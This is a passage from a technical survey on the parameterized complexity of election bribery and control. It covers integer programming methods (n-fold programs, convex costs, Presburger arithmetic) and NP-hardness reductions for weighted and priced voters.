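Knop and colleagues settled the Dodgson and Young cases by leaving ordinary integer programming. They used *Presburger arithmetic*, a logical language that combines linear inequalities over whole numbers with "and", "or", "not", "there is" and "for all". For a fixed T, p can become a Dodgson winner with a score of at most T if the following holds:

- there is an affordable bribery s and a set w of at most T swaps that makes p the Condorcet winner of the bribed election, such that
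- for all sets w′ of at most T − 1 swaps, no rival is the Condorcet winner of the bribed election after w′.

With T = 2, the switch from abc to bac in the example fails this condition, because a single swap on a cab ballot then makes a the Condorcet winner. The switch to bca satisfies it, because every rival then needs at least two swaps. An outer loop tries every relevant value of T, at most m²n of them for m candidates and n voters. For Young's rule, removed voters replace swaps.

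To decide such a formula, the algorithm tests its negation, which states that every choice of s and w either fails or has some w′ as a counterexample. It gives each alternative in an "or" a 0/1 variable z and adds M(1 − z) to the right-hand side of that alternative's inequalities, where the constant M is large enough that they hold automatically when z = 0. The result is a *parametric integer program*, which asks whether, for every whole-number x within certain limits, some whole-number y satisfies a system of inequalities in x and y. Friedrich Eisenbrand and Gennady Shmonin gave an algorithm for such programs in 2008.

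The running time is f(m) times a polynomial in the number of voters, where m is the number of candidates, so bribery under both rules is FPT in m, as is adding or deleting voters. But f is triple-exponential, one exponential more than for the type-count programs that use Lenstra's theorem. Knop and colleagues believe they could improve this, but doubt that a single exponential is possible. Their method also requires all voters to charge the same prices, and its running time is polynomial in the number of voters rather than in the number of digits needed to write that number.

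In *Multi-Party Campaigning*, Koutecký and Talmon later proved the more general theorem that deciding a formula with any number of alternations between "there is" and "for all" is FPT in the length of the formula and its largest coefficient. Coefficients are the numbers that multiply variables, and the constants on the other side of the inequalities may be huge. If T becomes a variable in the Dodgson formula, the loop is unnecessary and the number of voters appears only in the constants, so the theorem covers ballots given as counts, a case that Knop and colleagues had left open.

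"For all" can also cover an opponent's possible responses. In the nine-voter plurality election, where a has four votes, b three and c two, one bribe can make b win, but an opponent can then restore a's lead by moving one voter from b to a. A briber who expects this must move two voters from a to b, so that b still wins 4–3 after the opponent's move. Knop and colleagues showed that finding such a robust bribery is FPT in the number of voter types and the size of the winning condition, provided the budgets are small. Koutecký and Talmon extended the idea to campaigns with several rounds of bribes and counter-bribes, where each round adds a "there is" and a "for all".

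### Many candidates and the second level of the hierarchy

When the number of candidates is unlimited, these problems appear to be harder than anything in NP. The class $\Sigma_2^p$, the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, contains questions of the form "is there an X such that for all Y a quickly checkable condition holds?". Control under the three rules is in this class because X can be the chair's action together with evidence of p's score, and Y can be any possible evidence that a rival does better.

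*Very Hard Electoral Control Problems* (Fitzsimmons, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2018) proved that many of these problems are $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, meaning they are as hard as any problem in the class. The earlier *Hybrid Elections Broaden Complexity-Theoretic Resistance to Control* had shown only that several are hard for parallel access to NP. The table shows what the 2018 paper proved and what it conjectured.

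| Rule | Adding voters | Deleting voters | Adding candidates | Deleting candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodgson | conjectured | conjectured | proved | proved |
| Young | proved | proved | conjectured | conjectured |
| Kemeny | proved if ballots may omit candidates | conjectured | proved | proved if some candidates are protected |

*Kemeny Consensus Complexity* (2021) adds a related $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problem, deciding whether the chair can obtain a particular consensus ranking by deleting candidates. Neither paper classifies the complexity of bribery.

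The proof for deleting candidates under Kemeny's rule starts from the problem of deciding whether some setting of the x variables leaves no setting of the y variables that makes a formula true. Fitzsimmons and colleagues turn the formula into a graph with two vertices for each variable, one for "true" and one for "false". Deleting one vertex of an x pair fixes the value of that variable. The proof then uses *vertex covers*, sets of vertices that touch every edge. If the y variables can still make the formula true, no smallest cover contains a certain special vertex. If they cannot, the smallest cover needs one more vertex, and the special vertex can be part of it. In an example with one x, one y and three clauses, deleting one x vertex gives a smallest cover of 10 vertices, and deleting the other gives 11. Further translations turn the graph into an election in which the chair deletes candidates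 and the special vertex corresponds to p. The result holds even with four voters.

These results rule out any general translation into integer programs of polynomial size, unless NP equals $\Sigma_2^p$. Integer programming is in NP, so such a translation would put a $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problem in NP and collapse the polynomial hierarchy to NP, which few complexity theorists expect. If a loop over polynomially many programs could solve these problems, the hierarchy would also collapse, though to a slightly higher level. The programs for few candidates avoid this obstacle because their size grows at least as fast as m!.

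Fitzsimmons and colleagues instead used answer set programming, a logic-based method that can express problems at this level. They tested adding candidates under Kemeny's rule on 215 real elections from PrefLib, treating the last fifth of the candidates as possible spoilers. With an hour and 16 GB of memory for each election, the solver finished 114, ran out of memory on 56 and ran out of time on 45. The solver writes out every instance of every rule in the program before searching, and with around ten candidates the result was often too large.

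The elections singled out as solved had only two or three spoilers, so a chair could have tried every line-up, at most eight, and computed the Kemeny winner of each with an ordinary integer program. The combined search would matter more with dozens of possible spoilers, but the number of candidates was already the bottleneck.

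## Voters with individual prices

All the programs so far rely on voters with the same ballot being interchangeable, which fails when their prices differ. In *priced bribery*, which Faliszewski and colleagues defined alongside the basic problem, each voter has a price, and a briber with a total budget B can make a voter cast any ballot by paying that price. Two bca voters can be equally useful to the briber even though one charges seven times as much as the other.

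In the earlier ten-voter Borda election, five voters rank the candidates abc, three bca and two cab, and a briber wants c to finish first, at least in a tie. If the bca voters charge 1, 3 and 7 and everyone else charges 5, the cheapest plan costs 6. It moves one abc voter and the cheapest bca voter to cba, which leaves all three candidates on 10 points. If the abc voters charged 30 each, this plan would cost 31, and it would be cheaper to move the other five voters to cba for 21, which gives the same three-way tie.

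A type-count variable records that one bca voter moves but not which one, so the move could cost 1, 3 or 7. One remedy is to use a separate variable for each combination of ballot and price. Hemaspaandra and colleagues allow for prices under the Schulze method and ranked pairs, but their result requires both the number of candidates and the number of different prices as parameters. With three candidates and ten prices, splitting the types by price increases the two-list program from 12 variables to 66 and the worst-case bound $d^{2.5d}$ from $10^{32}$ to $10^{300}$. If every voter has a different price, the number of variables grows with the number of voters, and Lenstra's theorem no longer gives an FPT algorithm.

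In 2014, bribery with equal prices was known to be FPT in the number of candidates for many voting rules. With individual prices, Faliszewski and colleagues had an XP algorithm for approval voting and scoring rules, but nobody knew whether the problem was FPT or W[1]-hard. Bredereck, Chen and colleagues made this gap the second of their nine research challenges, asking for the exact parameterized complexity of swap bribery and shift bribery under each voting rule. In these problems, voters charge separately for each change to their ballots. Researchers have since answered most of the question with two techniques, one that keeps the number of integer variables small and one that lets it grow with the number of voters.

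### Bribing the cheapest voters first

If a briber wants x of the bca voters, and they differ only in price, the x cheapest will do. The cost of bribing x voters of one type is therefore a fixed function f(x). For prices of 1, 3 and 7, bribing one voter costs 1, two cost 4 and three cost 11. Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues keep one variable per type and replace the limit on the number of bribes with a budget on the sum of these functions:

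$$\sum_i f_i(b_i) \le B,$$

where $b_i$ is the number of type-i voters the briber recruits.

The functions are not linear, but they are convex, because each further voter costs at least as much as the one before. Convexity lets fractional variables do the work. For the bca voters, let w stand for the money spent on them, let $z_1$ be the number of recruits beyond the first, and let $z_2$ be the number beyond the second. The constraints are:

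$$z_1 \ge 0, \quad z_1 \ge x - 1, \quad z_2 \ge 0, \quad z_2 \ge x - 2, \quad w \ge x + 2z_1 + 4z_2.$$

Every recruit costs at least 1. Each one after the first costs an extra 2, and each one after the second costs a further 4. With x = 3, the smallest possible values are $z_1 = 2$ and $z_2 = 1$, so w is at least 3 + 4 + 4 = 11. With x = 2, w is at least 2 + 2 = 4.

The program then requires that the w-values of all types add up to at most B. A solver can make $z_1$ or $z_2$ larger than necessary, but this only raises w and uses more of the budget. So if the program has a solution, it has one in which each w equals the true cost.

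Only x has to be a whole number, and Lenstra's theorem limits only the number of whole-number variables, so the extra fractional variables add just a polynomial factor. For three candidates, the two-list program still has 12 whole-number variables and a bound of $10^{32}$ before that factor, even if every voter charges a different price.

The method fails when the cost function is concave, meaning that each further vote costs less than the last. Suppose the bca voters charged 7 for one vote, 10 for two and 11 for three. Linear constraints that allow bribing nobody for 0 and two voters for 10 also allow the point halfway between them, which is one voter for 5, but one voter costs 7. Extra fractional variables don't help, because their halfway values also satisfy the constraints. The halfway point is harmless when prices rise. If one vote costs 1 and two cost 4, it is one voter for 2, which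 is more than the actual price. Variables restricted to 0 and 1 could describe the discounted prices, but each voter type might need many of them.

The method needs a concave function when an inequality sets a lower bound on that function. Suppose three voters approve only b, and their ballots count 7, 3 and 1 times. A chair who may delete a limited number of voters starts with the heaviest, so b loses 7 approvals after one deletion, 10 after two and 11 after three. The program requires b to lose at least a certain number of approvals. The halfway point between no deletions and two deletions is one deletion and a loss of 5 approvals. One deletion can actually remove 7 approvals, so the chair can achieve the loss that the program assumes.

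### What the method settles

Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues proved that priced bribery and adding or deleting priced voters are FPT in the number of candidates under approval voting, all scoring rules and any other rule whose winners can be described by linear inequalities. This answered a question open since the first paper on bribery in 2006. They also showed that adding and deleting weighted voters is FPT under approval voting, where earlier work had given only an XP method.

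Bribery under approval voting becomes a covering problem in which each bribed voter ends up approving only p, which removes approvals from certain rivals. The number of approvals each rival must lose depends on p's final score. The number of bribes doesn't determine that score, because some of the bribed voters may have approved p already. The algorithm therefore tries every possible gain for p and solves one integer linear program for each.

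When voters have both prices and weights, the problems are already NP-hard with two candidates.

Stronger theorems existed before this work. Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues point out that Daniel Dadush, Chris Peikert and Santosh Vempala gave an FPT algorithm in 2011 for finding integer points in any convex region, with the number of variables as the parameter. The piecewise construction has the advantage that its proof is elementary and its output is an ordinary mixed integer program, which any commercial solver accepts.

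### Prices for every swap

*Swap Bribery* (Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2009) made the price depend on how much a ballot changes. Each voter has a separate price for each pair of candidates, which the briber pays to swap those two candidates when they are next to each other on the ballot. The cheapest way to turn one order into another is to swap exactly the pairs that the two orders rank differently. For example, turning abc into cab costs the voter's price for the pair a, c plus the price for b, c.

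*Shift bribery* allows only swaps that involve the preferred candidate. It suits a campaign that can move its own candidate up a voter's ranking but does not change the order of the rivals.

Under these prices, the voters of one type may have no single order from cheapest to most expensive. Suppose two abc voters charge to move c up their ballots. The first charges 1 to move c past b and another 5 to move it past a, while the second charges 4 and then 1. The first voter is cheaper if c needs to rise one place (1 versus 4), but the second is cheaper if c needs to reach the top (5 versus 6 in total). Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues could therefore extend their method to shift bribery only by assuming that the voters of each type have an order from cheapest to most expensive that is the same for every distance.

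Dorn and Schlotter's swap-bribery algorithm avoids the difficulty by requiring all voters to have the same prices, so the cost of a move depends only on the old and new ballots, as in the budget constraint shown earlier.

### One block per voter

Knop and colleagues stopped trying to keep the number of variables small. For the three-candidate Borda election, a simple version of their idea gives each voter six variables, one per preference order. The variable for an order is 1 if the voter ends up with that order and 0 otherwise. Ten million voters therefore need 60 million variables.

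A program of this size is manageable because of its shape. Its constraints form the matrix

$$E = \begin{pmatrix} D & D & \cdots & D \\ A & 0 & \cdots & 0 \\ 0 & A & \cdots & 0 \\ \vdots & \vdots & \ddots & \vdots \\ 0 & 0 & \cdots & A \end{pmatrix},$$

in which each column of blocks belongs to one voter. With the orders listed as abc, acb, bac, bca, cab, cba and a briber who wants c to win, the two blocks are:

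$$D = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & -1 & -1 & 1 & 1 & 2 \\ -1 & 1 & -2 & -1 & 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top row of D holds c's points minus a's points on each ballot, and the bottom row holds c's points minus b's. Summing these two shared rows over all voters gives c's lead over each rival, and neither lead may be negative. The row A requires each voter, separately, to cast exactly one ballot. A matrix built like this defines an *n-fold integer program*, where n is the number of blocks.

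The prices go into the objective that the solver minimises, not into D or A. Each of a voter's six variables has as its coefficient the price of moving that voter to the corresponding order, which is 0 for the original order. The briber then compares the minimum with the budget. Control by deleting voters can be modelled the same way, by giving each voter a seventh option, "does not vote", with zeros in D and the cost of deleting that voter as its price.

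Putting the budget constraint in a row of the matrix would not work. Knop and colleagues show that n-fold programs are NP-hard when the shared rows may contain large numbers, even with one variable per block and a single shared row. Such a program can encode subset sum, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up exactly to a given target.

Their general problem, which they call multi-bribery, has several kinds of price at once. Besides swap prices there is a one-time fee for influencing a voter at all, and prices for adding or deleting the voter. Other problems in this field are special cases:

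| Problem | Prices that produce it |
|---|---|
| Priced bribery | A one-time fee per voter, after which all swaps are free |
| Swap bribery | No fee, and a price for each swap |
| Shift bribery | The same, with infinite prices for swaps that leave out the preferred candidate |
| A coalition casting false ballots | Free changes for members, an infinite fee for everyone else |
| Dodgson score | A price of 1 for every swap, with the aim of making a Condorcet winner |
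| Young score | A price of 1 for every deleted voter, with the same aim |

### Improving a plan in short steps

The solver for n-fold programs starts from any plan that meets the constraints and makes it cheaper step by step. Under a scoring rule, it can start from a plan in which every voter ranks the preferred candidate first, though this plan is expensive.

Suppose the bca voters again charge 1, 3 and 7 and everyone else 5, and the current plan moves two abc voters to cab for 10. Candidate c then leads a by 1 point and b by 2. The next step changes three ballots at once:

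- The first bribed voter goes back to abc, which saves 5.
- The second moves from cab to cba, which costs nothing extra, since the briber has already paid for that vote.
- The cheapest bca voter moves to cba, which costs 1.

Together, these changes produce the three-way tie at a total price of 6. None of them would have helped alone, because the first makes c lose, the second saves nothing and the third raises the total price.

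A step is a list g of whole-number changes to the variables with Eg = 0, so every equation still holds afterwards. (Extra variables record c's leads, which turns the score inequalities into equations.) Some steps are sums of smaller steps that never change the same variable in opposite directions. The steps that cannot be split this way form the *Graver basis* of E, which is finite. If no step in the Graver basis improves a plan, the plan is optimal.

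In an n-fold program, each step in the Graver basis changes only a limited number of blocks, by limited amounts, and these limits depend on D and A but not on n. Any plan that is not optimal can therefore be improved by a change that involves only a few voters, however many there are.

To find a good step, the solver goes through the voters one at a time. For each possible running total in the shared rows, it records the cheapest set of changes to the voters processed so far that produces it. Since steps are short, the running totals stay within a range that doesn't depend on the number of voters.

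Koutecký traces the theory behind this in *A Brief History of Parameterized Algorithms for Block-Structured Integer Programs* (2025). Jesús De Loera and colleagues introduced n-fold programs under that name in 2008, with only an XP algorithm. Raymond Hemmecke, Shmuel Onn and Lyubov Romanchuk added the search through running totals in 2013, giving an FPT algorithm.

### From m! variables to m²

The 2013 algorithm takes time

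$$a^{O(trs + t^2 s)} \cdot n^3 L,$$

where each block has t variables and s rows of its own, r is the number of shared rows, a is the largest number in the matrix and L is the length of the remaining input. Since t is in the exponent, a block with one variable for each of the m! orders would again give a double-exponential running time.

Knop and colleagues describe a new ballot by each candidate's rank and by 0/1 variables for each pair of candidates. After a switch from abc to cab, the ranks of a, b and c are 2, 3 and 1, and the pair variables record that c is now above a and b. Comparing the pair variables with constants for the original ballot shows which swaps the briber has to pay for.

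The program also needs conditions such as "no two candidates share a rank", and every voter's block must contain the same coefficients. They show how to write logical conditions in this form. If f and g are 0/1 variables, for instance, the equation

$$2e = f + g + h,$$

with e and h also restricted to 0 and 1, makes e equal to 1 exactly when f or g is 1. The extra variable h is there only to make the right-hand side even.

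After all these conversions, t, r, s and a are each of order m². The exponent trs + t²s is then of order m⁶, and the running time for scoring rules that give at most m points per ballot is

$$2^{O(m^6 \log m)} \cdot n^3.$$

Copeland voting has the same bound, and its algorithm loops over outcome tables. The bound for maximin has n⁴ instead of n³ because the algorithm also tries every possible score for the winner. Kemeny's rule needs shared rows that compare rankings, which replaces m⁶ with (m!)⁶ and makes the running time double-exponential again. The result is still the first FPT algorithm for swap bribery under Kemeny's rule.

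Knop and colleagues present this as the solution to the second challenge, but neither this method nor the convex-cost method covers Dodgson's or Young's rule. For those two rules, the algorithm based on Presburger arithmetic requires all voters to charge the same prices.

### The new bound at three candidates

Dorn and Schlotter's algorithm handles only uniform prices and takes time $2^{2^{O(m)}}$ times a polynomial in the input size. A single exponential grows far more slowly, but it is not smaller for every m. The table sets all hidden constants to 1 and omits the factors that depend on the number of voters. The middle columns use the bound $d^{2.5d}$ for programs with d integer variables, and the last column uses $2^{m^6 \log_2 m}$, which equals $m^{m^6}$.

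| Candidates | Swap bribery, uniform prices, d = (m!)² | Priced bribery with convex costs, d = 2 · m! | Swap bribery with individual prices, n-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $10^{140}$ | $10^{32}$ | $10^{348}$ |
| 4 | $10^{3975}$ | $10^{202}$ | $10^{2466}$ |
| 5 | $10^{149701}$ | $10^{1428}$ | $10^{10921}$ |

With three candidates, the exponent m⁶ log₂ m is 729 × 1.58, or about 1,155, and the new bound is more than 200 digits longer than the old one. With four candidates, the new bound becomes the smaller one. Only with seven does it fall below the bound for the convex-cost program, which solves only the easier problem of priced bribery. No one could run a computation as long as any of these bounds, and the true constants could move the crossing points in either direction.

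A later paper by the same researchers, *Combinatorial n-fold Integer Programming and Applications* (Knop, Koutecký and Mnich, 2017), improves the bound by returning to the simple program with one variable per possible ballot. Its algorithm exploits the fact that each block has only a single row of ones. For such programs the time is

$$t^{O(r)} (ar)^{r^2} \cdot n^3 L,$$

and the number of variables per block, t, is no longer raised to a power that depends on t itself. For Borda with three candidates, t = 6, r = 2 and a = 2. If the hidden constant is again set to 1, the part that doesn't depend on the electorate is 6² × 4⁴ = 9,216, compared with $10^{348}$ before. For five candidates it is about 4 × 10²⁷. In general it is $m^{O(m^2)}$.

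The same paper gives a faster algorithm for the covering problem that arises when deleting approval voters with individual prices. With m candidates, the running time falls from double-exponential in m to $m^{O(m^2)}$. If the input lists ballots with counts, the time grows only with the logarithm of the number of voters.

### Faster algorithms for block-structured programs

The factor n³ is a problem of its own, because for ten million voters it is $10^{21}$. *An Algorithmic Theory of Integer Programming* (Eisenbrand, Hunkenschröder and colleagues, 2019) reduces it to nearly n, with an algorithm for n-fold programs that takes time

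$$a^{O(r^2 s + r s^2)} \cdot nt \log(nt) \cdot L.$$

For ten million voters, n log₂ n is about 2.3 × 10⁸. Here t is outside the exponent. For the simple program with one variable per ballot, where s = 1 and r = m − 1, the formula again gives $m^{O(m^2)}$, now multiplied by little more than the number of voters. The dependence on m does not improve in this way for the rank-based program, where r and s are both of order m² and the exponent is still of order m⁶.

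The same work proves a much more general theorem, which Eisenbrand, Hunkenschröder and colleagues (2025) published in *Sparse Integer Programming Is Fixed-Parameter Tractable*. By this theorem, integer programs are FPT in two numbers, the largest coefficient and a measure d of how sparse the matrix is. Roughly, d is small if removing a few rows splits the program into independent pieces, and each piece can be split again in the same way. An n-fold program with small blocks is one example. Another would be the program for an election in which a candidate has to win the national vote and also come first in every region, so that each region's voters share some rows of their own.

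As with prices per voter type, the shape of the cost function matters. The theorem still holds when the quantity to minimise is a sum of convex functions of the individual variables. With concave functions, the problem is NP-hard even when both parameters are small.

Koutecký's review describes two further results that bear on elections. One concerns integer programs with many identical blocks. If voters are grouped by ballot and price list, the running time can depend polynomially on the number of groups and on the logarithm of the number of voters. An election with ten million voters but only a thousand such groups then takes little more time to solve than one with a thousand voters. This saves no time when every voter has a different price list.

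The other result allows arbitrarily large numbers in the shared rows, provided that the shared block is the same for every voter. This holds under a scoring rule, since a given ballot awards the same points whoever casts it. The result therefore removes the assumption that a ballot gives no candidate more than m points. The proof splits the blocks into simpler ones until only a few kinds are left, then solves the remaining program with Lenstra's algorithm.

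Two lower bounds on the dependence on the block sizes assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Knop and colleagues showed in 2017 that, under the hypothesis, no algorithm solves n-fold programs in time $a^{o(\sqrt[3]{rst})}$ times a polynomial in n. Eisenbrand and colleagues derived a double-exponential lower bound in the sparsity measure from the same hypothesis. Both implications remain valid, but the 3-SAT algorithm that Anthropic published in 2026 refutes the hypothesis, so the bounds no longer rule out faster algorithms. The NP-hardness of programs with large numbers in non-identical shared blocks does not depend on the hypothesis.

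### Tests

In a 2015 conference version of their paper, Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues ran a small test of the convex-cost method. They solved their mixed programs with an off-the-shelf solver and compared the running times with those of a direct integer program that does not exploit the small number of candidates. They concluded that programs of this kind can be very efficient in practice, but called the comparison preliminary and asked for a more thorough one.

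In *Evaluating and Tuning n-fold Integer Programming*, Altmanová, Knop and Koutecký (2018) tested a solver for n-fold programs that works by short steps. They let the user lower the limit on step length, so that the solver considers fewer possible steps than the theory requires. At first, lowering the limit only meant that the solver took more steps to reach the optimum. At still lower limits, it got stuck at solutions that no permitted step could improve, although better ones existed. Knop and colleagues took these experiments as a sign that the approach could become practical. Their own paper on bribery is purely theoretical, and Koutecký's review mentions no run of an n-fold solver on election data.

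## Weighted voters, many candidates and other cases with no small program

An n-fold program can give every voter a different price because prices appear only in the quantity to minimise. Weights are harder to handle because they multiply the entries in each voter's block. A ballot with weight 7, for example, gives each candidate seven times the usual points. The shared rows then contain large numbers that differ between voters, and solving programs of that kind is NP-hard. The difficulty is not specific to n-fold programs, since bribery is NP-hard even with two candidates when voters have both weights and prices.

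### What a reduction rules out

The earlier translation of Hitting Set into a plurality election is a *reduction*, a polynomial-time procedure that turns every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same yes-or-no answer.

Every bribery problem in NP, even an NP-hard one, has an integer program of polynomial size, for instance one with a separate variable for each voter, because integer programming is NP-complete. But if a problem is NP-hard with two candidates, it has no program whose number of whole-number variables depends only on the number of candidates, unless P = NP. With two candidates, such a program would have a fixed number of whole-number variables, and Lenstra's algorithm would solve it in polynomial time. The same argument rules out a loop over polynomially many such programs, as well as programs with extra fractional variables, such as those of the convex-cost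 method.

### Equal halves

Partition is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers with an even total splits into two groups with equal sums. For example, 1, 2, 3 and 4 split into 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Faliszewski and colleagues turn such a list into a plurality election between two candidates, p and c. Each number becomes a voter for c whose weight and price both equal that number. The briber's budget is half the total.

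With the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, c starts with 10 votes and the budget is 5. To tie, p needs a weight of at least 5. Each unit of weight costs one unit of money, so a successful bribery buys exactly 5, either from the voters with weights 1 and 4 or from those with weights 2 and 3. For any list, bribery can succeed exactly when the numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, and the bribed voters form one of those groups. With the numbers 1, 1 and 4, the budget is 3. The briber cannot afford the heaviest voter, and buying the other two leaves c ahead by 4 to 2.

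The reduction also works if p has to win alone, provided we add one voter who already supports p and has weight 1 and price 0.

The direct integer program for this bribery has a variable $x_i$ for each voter, equal to 1 if the briber buys voter i and 0 otherwise. If the numbers are $s_1, \ldots, s_n$ and their total is 2S, the constraints are:

$$\sum_i s_i x_i \ge S, \qquad \sum_i s_i x_i \le S.$$

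Setting every $x_i$ to ½ satisfies both, whatever the numbers are. The LP relaxation therefore has a solution even for 1, 1 and 4, where the bribery is impossible.

### Weights or prices alone

Under plurality, bribery stays in P for any number of candidates if voters have weights or prices but not both. Bribing the heaviest voters is not always best. Suppose candidate a has two voters of weight 4, b has one of weight 5 and p has one of weight 2, and the briber can change one ballot to make p win. Bribing the weight-5 voter gives p 7 points, but a still has 8. Bribing a weight-4 voter makes p win with 6 points, against 5 for b and 4 for a.

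The algorithm of Faliszewski and colleagues tries different limits r on the rivals' final scores. For each r, it buys each rival's heaviest voters (or cheapest, if voters have prices) until no rival exceeds r, then buys the heaviest or cheapest remaining voters until p reaches r. With prices, r is at most the number of voters, so the algorithm tries every value. With weights there can be too many values, so it tries only the scores a rival could have after losing some number of its heaviest voters. In the example these are 8, 4 and 0 for a, and 5 and 0 for b. The algorithm finds the winning bribe at r = 5.

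Plurality bribery with both weights and prices is hard only when the numbers can be large. If the input gives either the weights or the prices in unary, the problem is in P again. A number in unary takes as many symbols as its value, so 1,000 takes a thousand symbols instead of ten binary digits. With an input that long, an algorithm can go through every possible total in polynomial time.

That algorithm must consider lowering the rivals and raising p together. Suppose c has two voters, one with weight and price 10 and the other with weight and price 7, and p has none. The cheapest way to bring c down to 10 is to buy the second voter, but p then has only 7, so the briber must buy the first voter too, for a total of 17. Buying only the first voter costs 10 and makes p win by 10 to 7. The algorithm therefore tries each rival as the strongest one after the bribery, together with each amount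 the briber might spend on that rival's voters. That rival's remaining weight is then the limit for every other rival.

Weights alone make plurality bribery hard if the briber may not ask anyone to vote for p, a restriction a briber might accept to avoid suspicion. Suppose p has one voter of weight 5, voters with weights 1, 2, 3 and 4 all support a, and the only other candidate, b, has no votes. The three scores must add up to 15 and p cannot gain votes, so p can win only if a and b finish with exactly 5 each. The briber must again split a's voters into two groups of equal weight. This version is NP-complete with weights but in P with prices alone.

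### Scoring rules and heavy voters

For other scoring rules, weights alone usually make bribery NP-complete. Consider a rule that gives $\alpha_1 \ge \alpha_2 \ge \cdots \ge \alpha_m$ points for the m positions on a ballot, with m fixed. Faliszewski and colleagues proved that weighted bribery is in P if $\alpha_2 = \cdots = \alpha_m$ and NP-complete otherwise. Results that classify every rule in a family this way are called *dichotomy theorems*. The problem is in P for plurality, rules that always elect the same candidates as plurality, and the trivial rule under which everyone ties. If voters also have prices, it remains in P only for the trivial rule.

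The table compares plurality with Borda for three candidates.

| Voters have | Plurality, any number of candidates | Borda, three candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | P | P |
| Weights | P | NP-complete |
| Both | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Both, weights in unary | P | P |
| Both, prices in unary | P | NP-complete |

Veto voting, in which each voter votes against one candidate and the candidate with the fewest vetoes wins, shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose the candidates are p, a and b, and every voter vetoes p. Ten voters have weight 1, and four have weights 2, 4, 6 and 8, so p has 30 vetoes. The briber can change four ballots. To win, p can keep at most 10 vetoes, so the four bribed voters must have a total weight of at least 20. Only the four heaviest voters have that much weight together. They must then split their vetoes evenly between a and b, which is possible because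 2 + 8 = 4 + 6.

The general proof builds on a dichotomy that Edith and Lane Hemaspaandra proved in 2007 for coalitions that cast false ballots. In the bribery version, the coalition members start with p in last place, and the briber can change as many ballots as the coalition has members. The construction gives each member at least twice the weight of any voter outside the coalition. Bribing an outsider can raise p's score relative to a rival's by at most twice the outsider's weight times $\alpha_1$ (taking $\alpha_m$ as 0). Moving p from last to first on a member's ballot gains at least that much, so the briber never needs to bribe outsiders.

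This would fail with heavy outsiders, but each can be split into several lighter voters with the same ballot without changing the election. To keep the number of new voters small, the proof starts from a version of Partition in which no number is far below the average.

Prices don't cause this difficulty because they stop mattering once the briber has paid. Two bribed abc voters who charged 1 and 7 can swap their new ballots without affecting the result. If they instead have weights 1 and 7, a swap can change the result, so a plan has to specify who receives which ballot.

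### Five candidates under ranked pairs

Under ranked pairs, manipulation by a weighted coalition becomes hard at five candidates. Hemaspaandra and colleagues studied a coalition that coordinates false ballots to make a candidate p win. With up to four candidates, finding suitable ballots takes polynomial time, because if any set of false ballots makes p win, there is also a single ballot with p first that makes p win when every member casts it. With four candidates, there are only six such ballots to try.

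With five or more candidates, the problem is NP-complete. The proof uses candidates p, $a_1$, $a_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$, and the ballots outside the coalition ensure that $b_1$ and $b_2$ each beat p by 2. p can finish first only if the method places it above $b_1$ and $b_2$ indirectly, through the chains p, $a_1$, $b_1$ and p, $a_2$, $b_2$. The method considers the contests between each $a_i$ and $b_i$ early enough only if every coalition member ranks $a_1$ above $b_1$ and $a_2$ above $b_2$, which makes the margin in both contests 4.

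The largest margins, however, already place $b_1$ above $a_2$ and $b_2$ above $a_1$. If the coalition makes $b_1$ beat $b_2$, the method places $b_1$ above $b_2$, and therefore above $a_1$, before it reaches the contest between $a_1$ and $b_1$. This breaks the first chain, and p finishes below $b_1$. If $b_2$ beats $b_1$ instead, the second chain breaks. So $b_1$ and $b_2$ must tie, with half the coalition's weight ranking $b_1$ higher and the other half ranking $b_2$ higher. The members' weights are six times the numbers in a Partition instance.

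If a coalition can make p a co-winner under the Schulze method, it can do so with identical ballots, however many candidates there are. This makes the weighted problem FPT in the number of candidates. Identical ballots are not always enough to make p the only winner.

### Covering with multiplicities

The convex-cost method of Bredereck and colleagues works when one fixed order of the voters in a type, such as cheapest first, is best for every purpose. When voters have weights, there may be no such order. Suppose one registered voter of weight 5 votes acb under Borda, giving a 10 points, c 5 and b none. The chair wants c to win and can add bca voters with weights 1, 2, 3 and 4. Adding a total weight of w brings c to 5 + w points and b to 2w. To at least tie with a, c needs w to be at least 5, and to at least tie with b, it needs w to be at most 5. The chair must therefore find voters whose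 weights add up to exactly 5. A heavier voter helps c more against a but hurts c more against b, so neither heaviest first nor lightest first is right.

Bredereck and colleagues prove a general version of this for covering problems. Each available set contains some number of copies of each element, and the task is to pick at most a given number of sets that together contain enough copies of each element. The problem is NP-complete with only two elements. The proof reduces from a variant of Partition that asks whether exactly half of the numbers in a list add up to a given target.

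For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, a target of 5 and a limit of two sets, the four sets could contain:

| Number | Copies of the first element | Copies of the second element |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99 |
| 2 | 2 | 98 |
| 3 | 3 | 97 |
| 4 | 4 | 96 |

The requirements are 5 copies of the first element and 195 of the second. One set cannot supply 195 copies, so the cover needs two. Their numbers must then add up to at least 5 to meet the first requirement and at most 5 to meet the second.

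If the sets have individual costs, the problem is NP-complete even with one element. Each number k in a Partition instance becomes a set with k copies of the element and cost k, and half the total is both the requirement and the budget. This is the plurality reduction written as a covering problem, with copies in place of weights. By contrast, a weighted approval ballot counts equally for every candidate it approves, so the heaviest ballot of each type is always the most useful and the convex-cost method still applies.

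### Exact cover and many candidates

When the number of candidates can grow, bribery can be hard without weights or prices. For approval voting, Faliszewski and colleagues start from *exact cover by 3-sets*. An instance has 3t elements and m sets of three elements each, and asks whether t of the sets cover every element exactly once. Each element becomes a candidate, and p is one more candidate. The voters are:

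- for each set, one voter who approves its three elements;
- for each element, enough voters who approve only that element to bring it to m + 1 approvals;
- m − t voters who approve only p.

The briber can change t ballots. Each bribe adds at most one approval for p, so p finishes with at most m approvals. All 3t rivals start with m + 1, so each must lose at least one. A bribe removes approvals from at most three rivals, so t bribes are enough only if the bribed voters each approved three rivals and no two of these voters approved the same rival. Their sets then form an exact cover.

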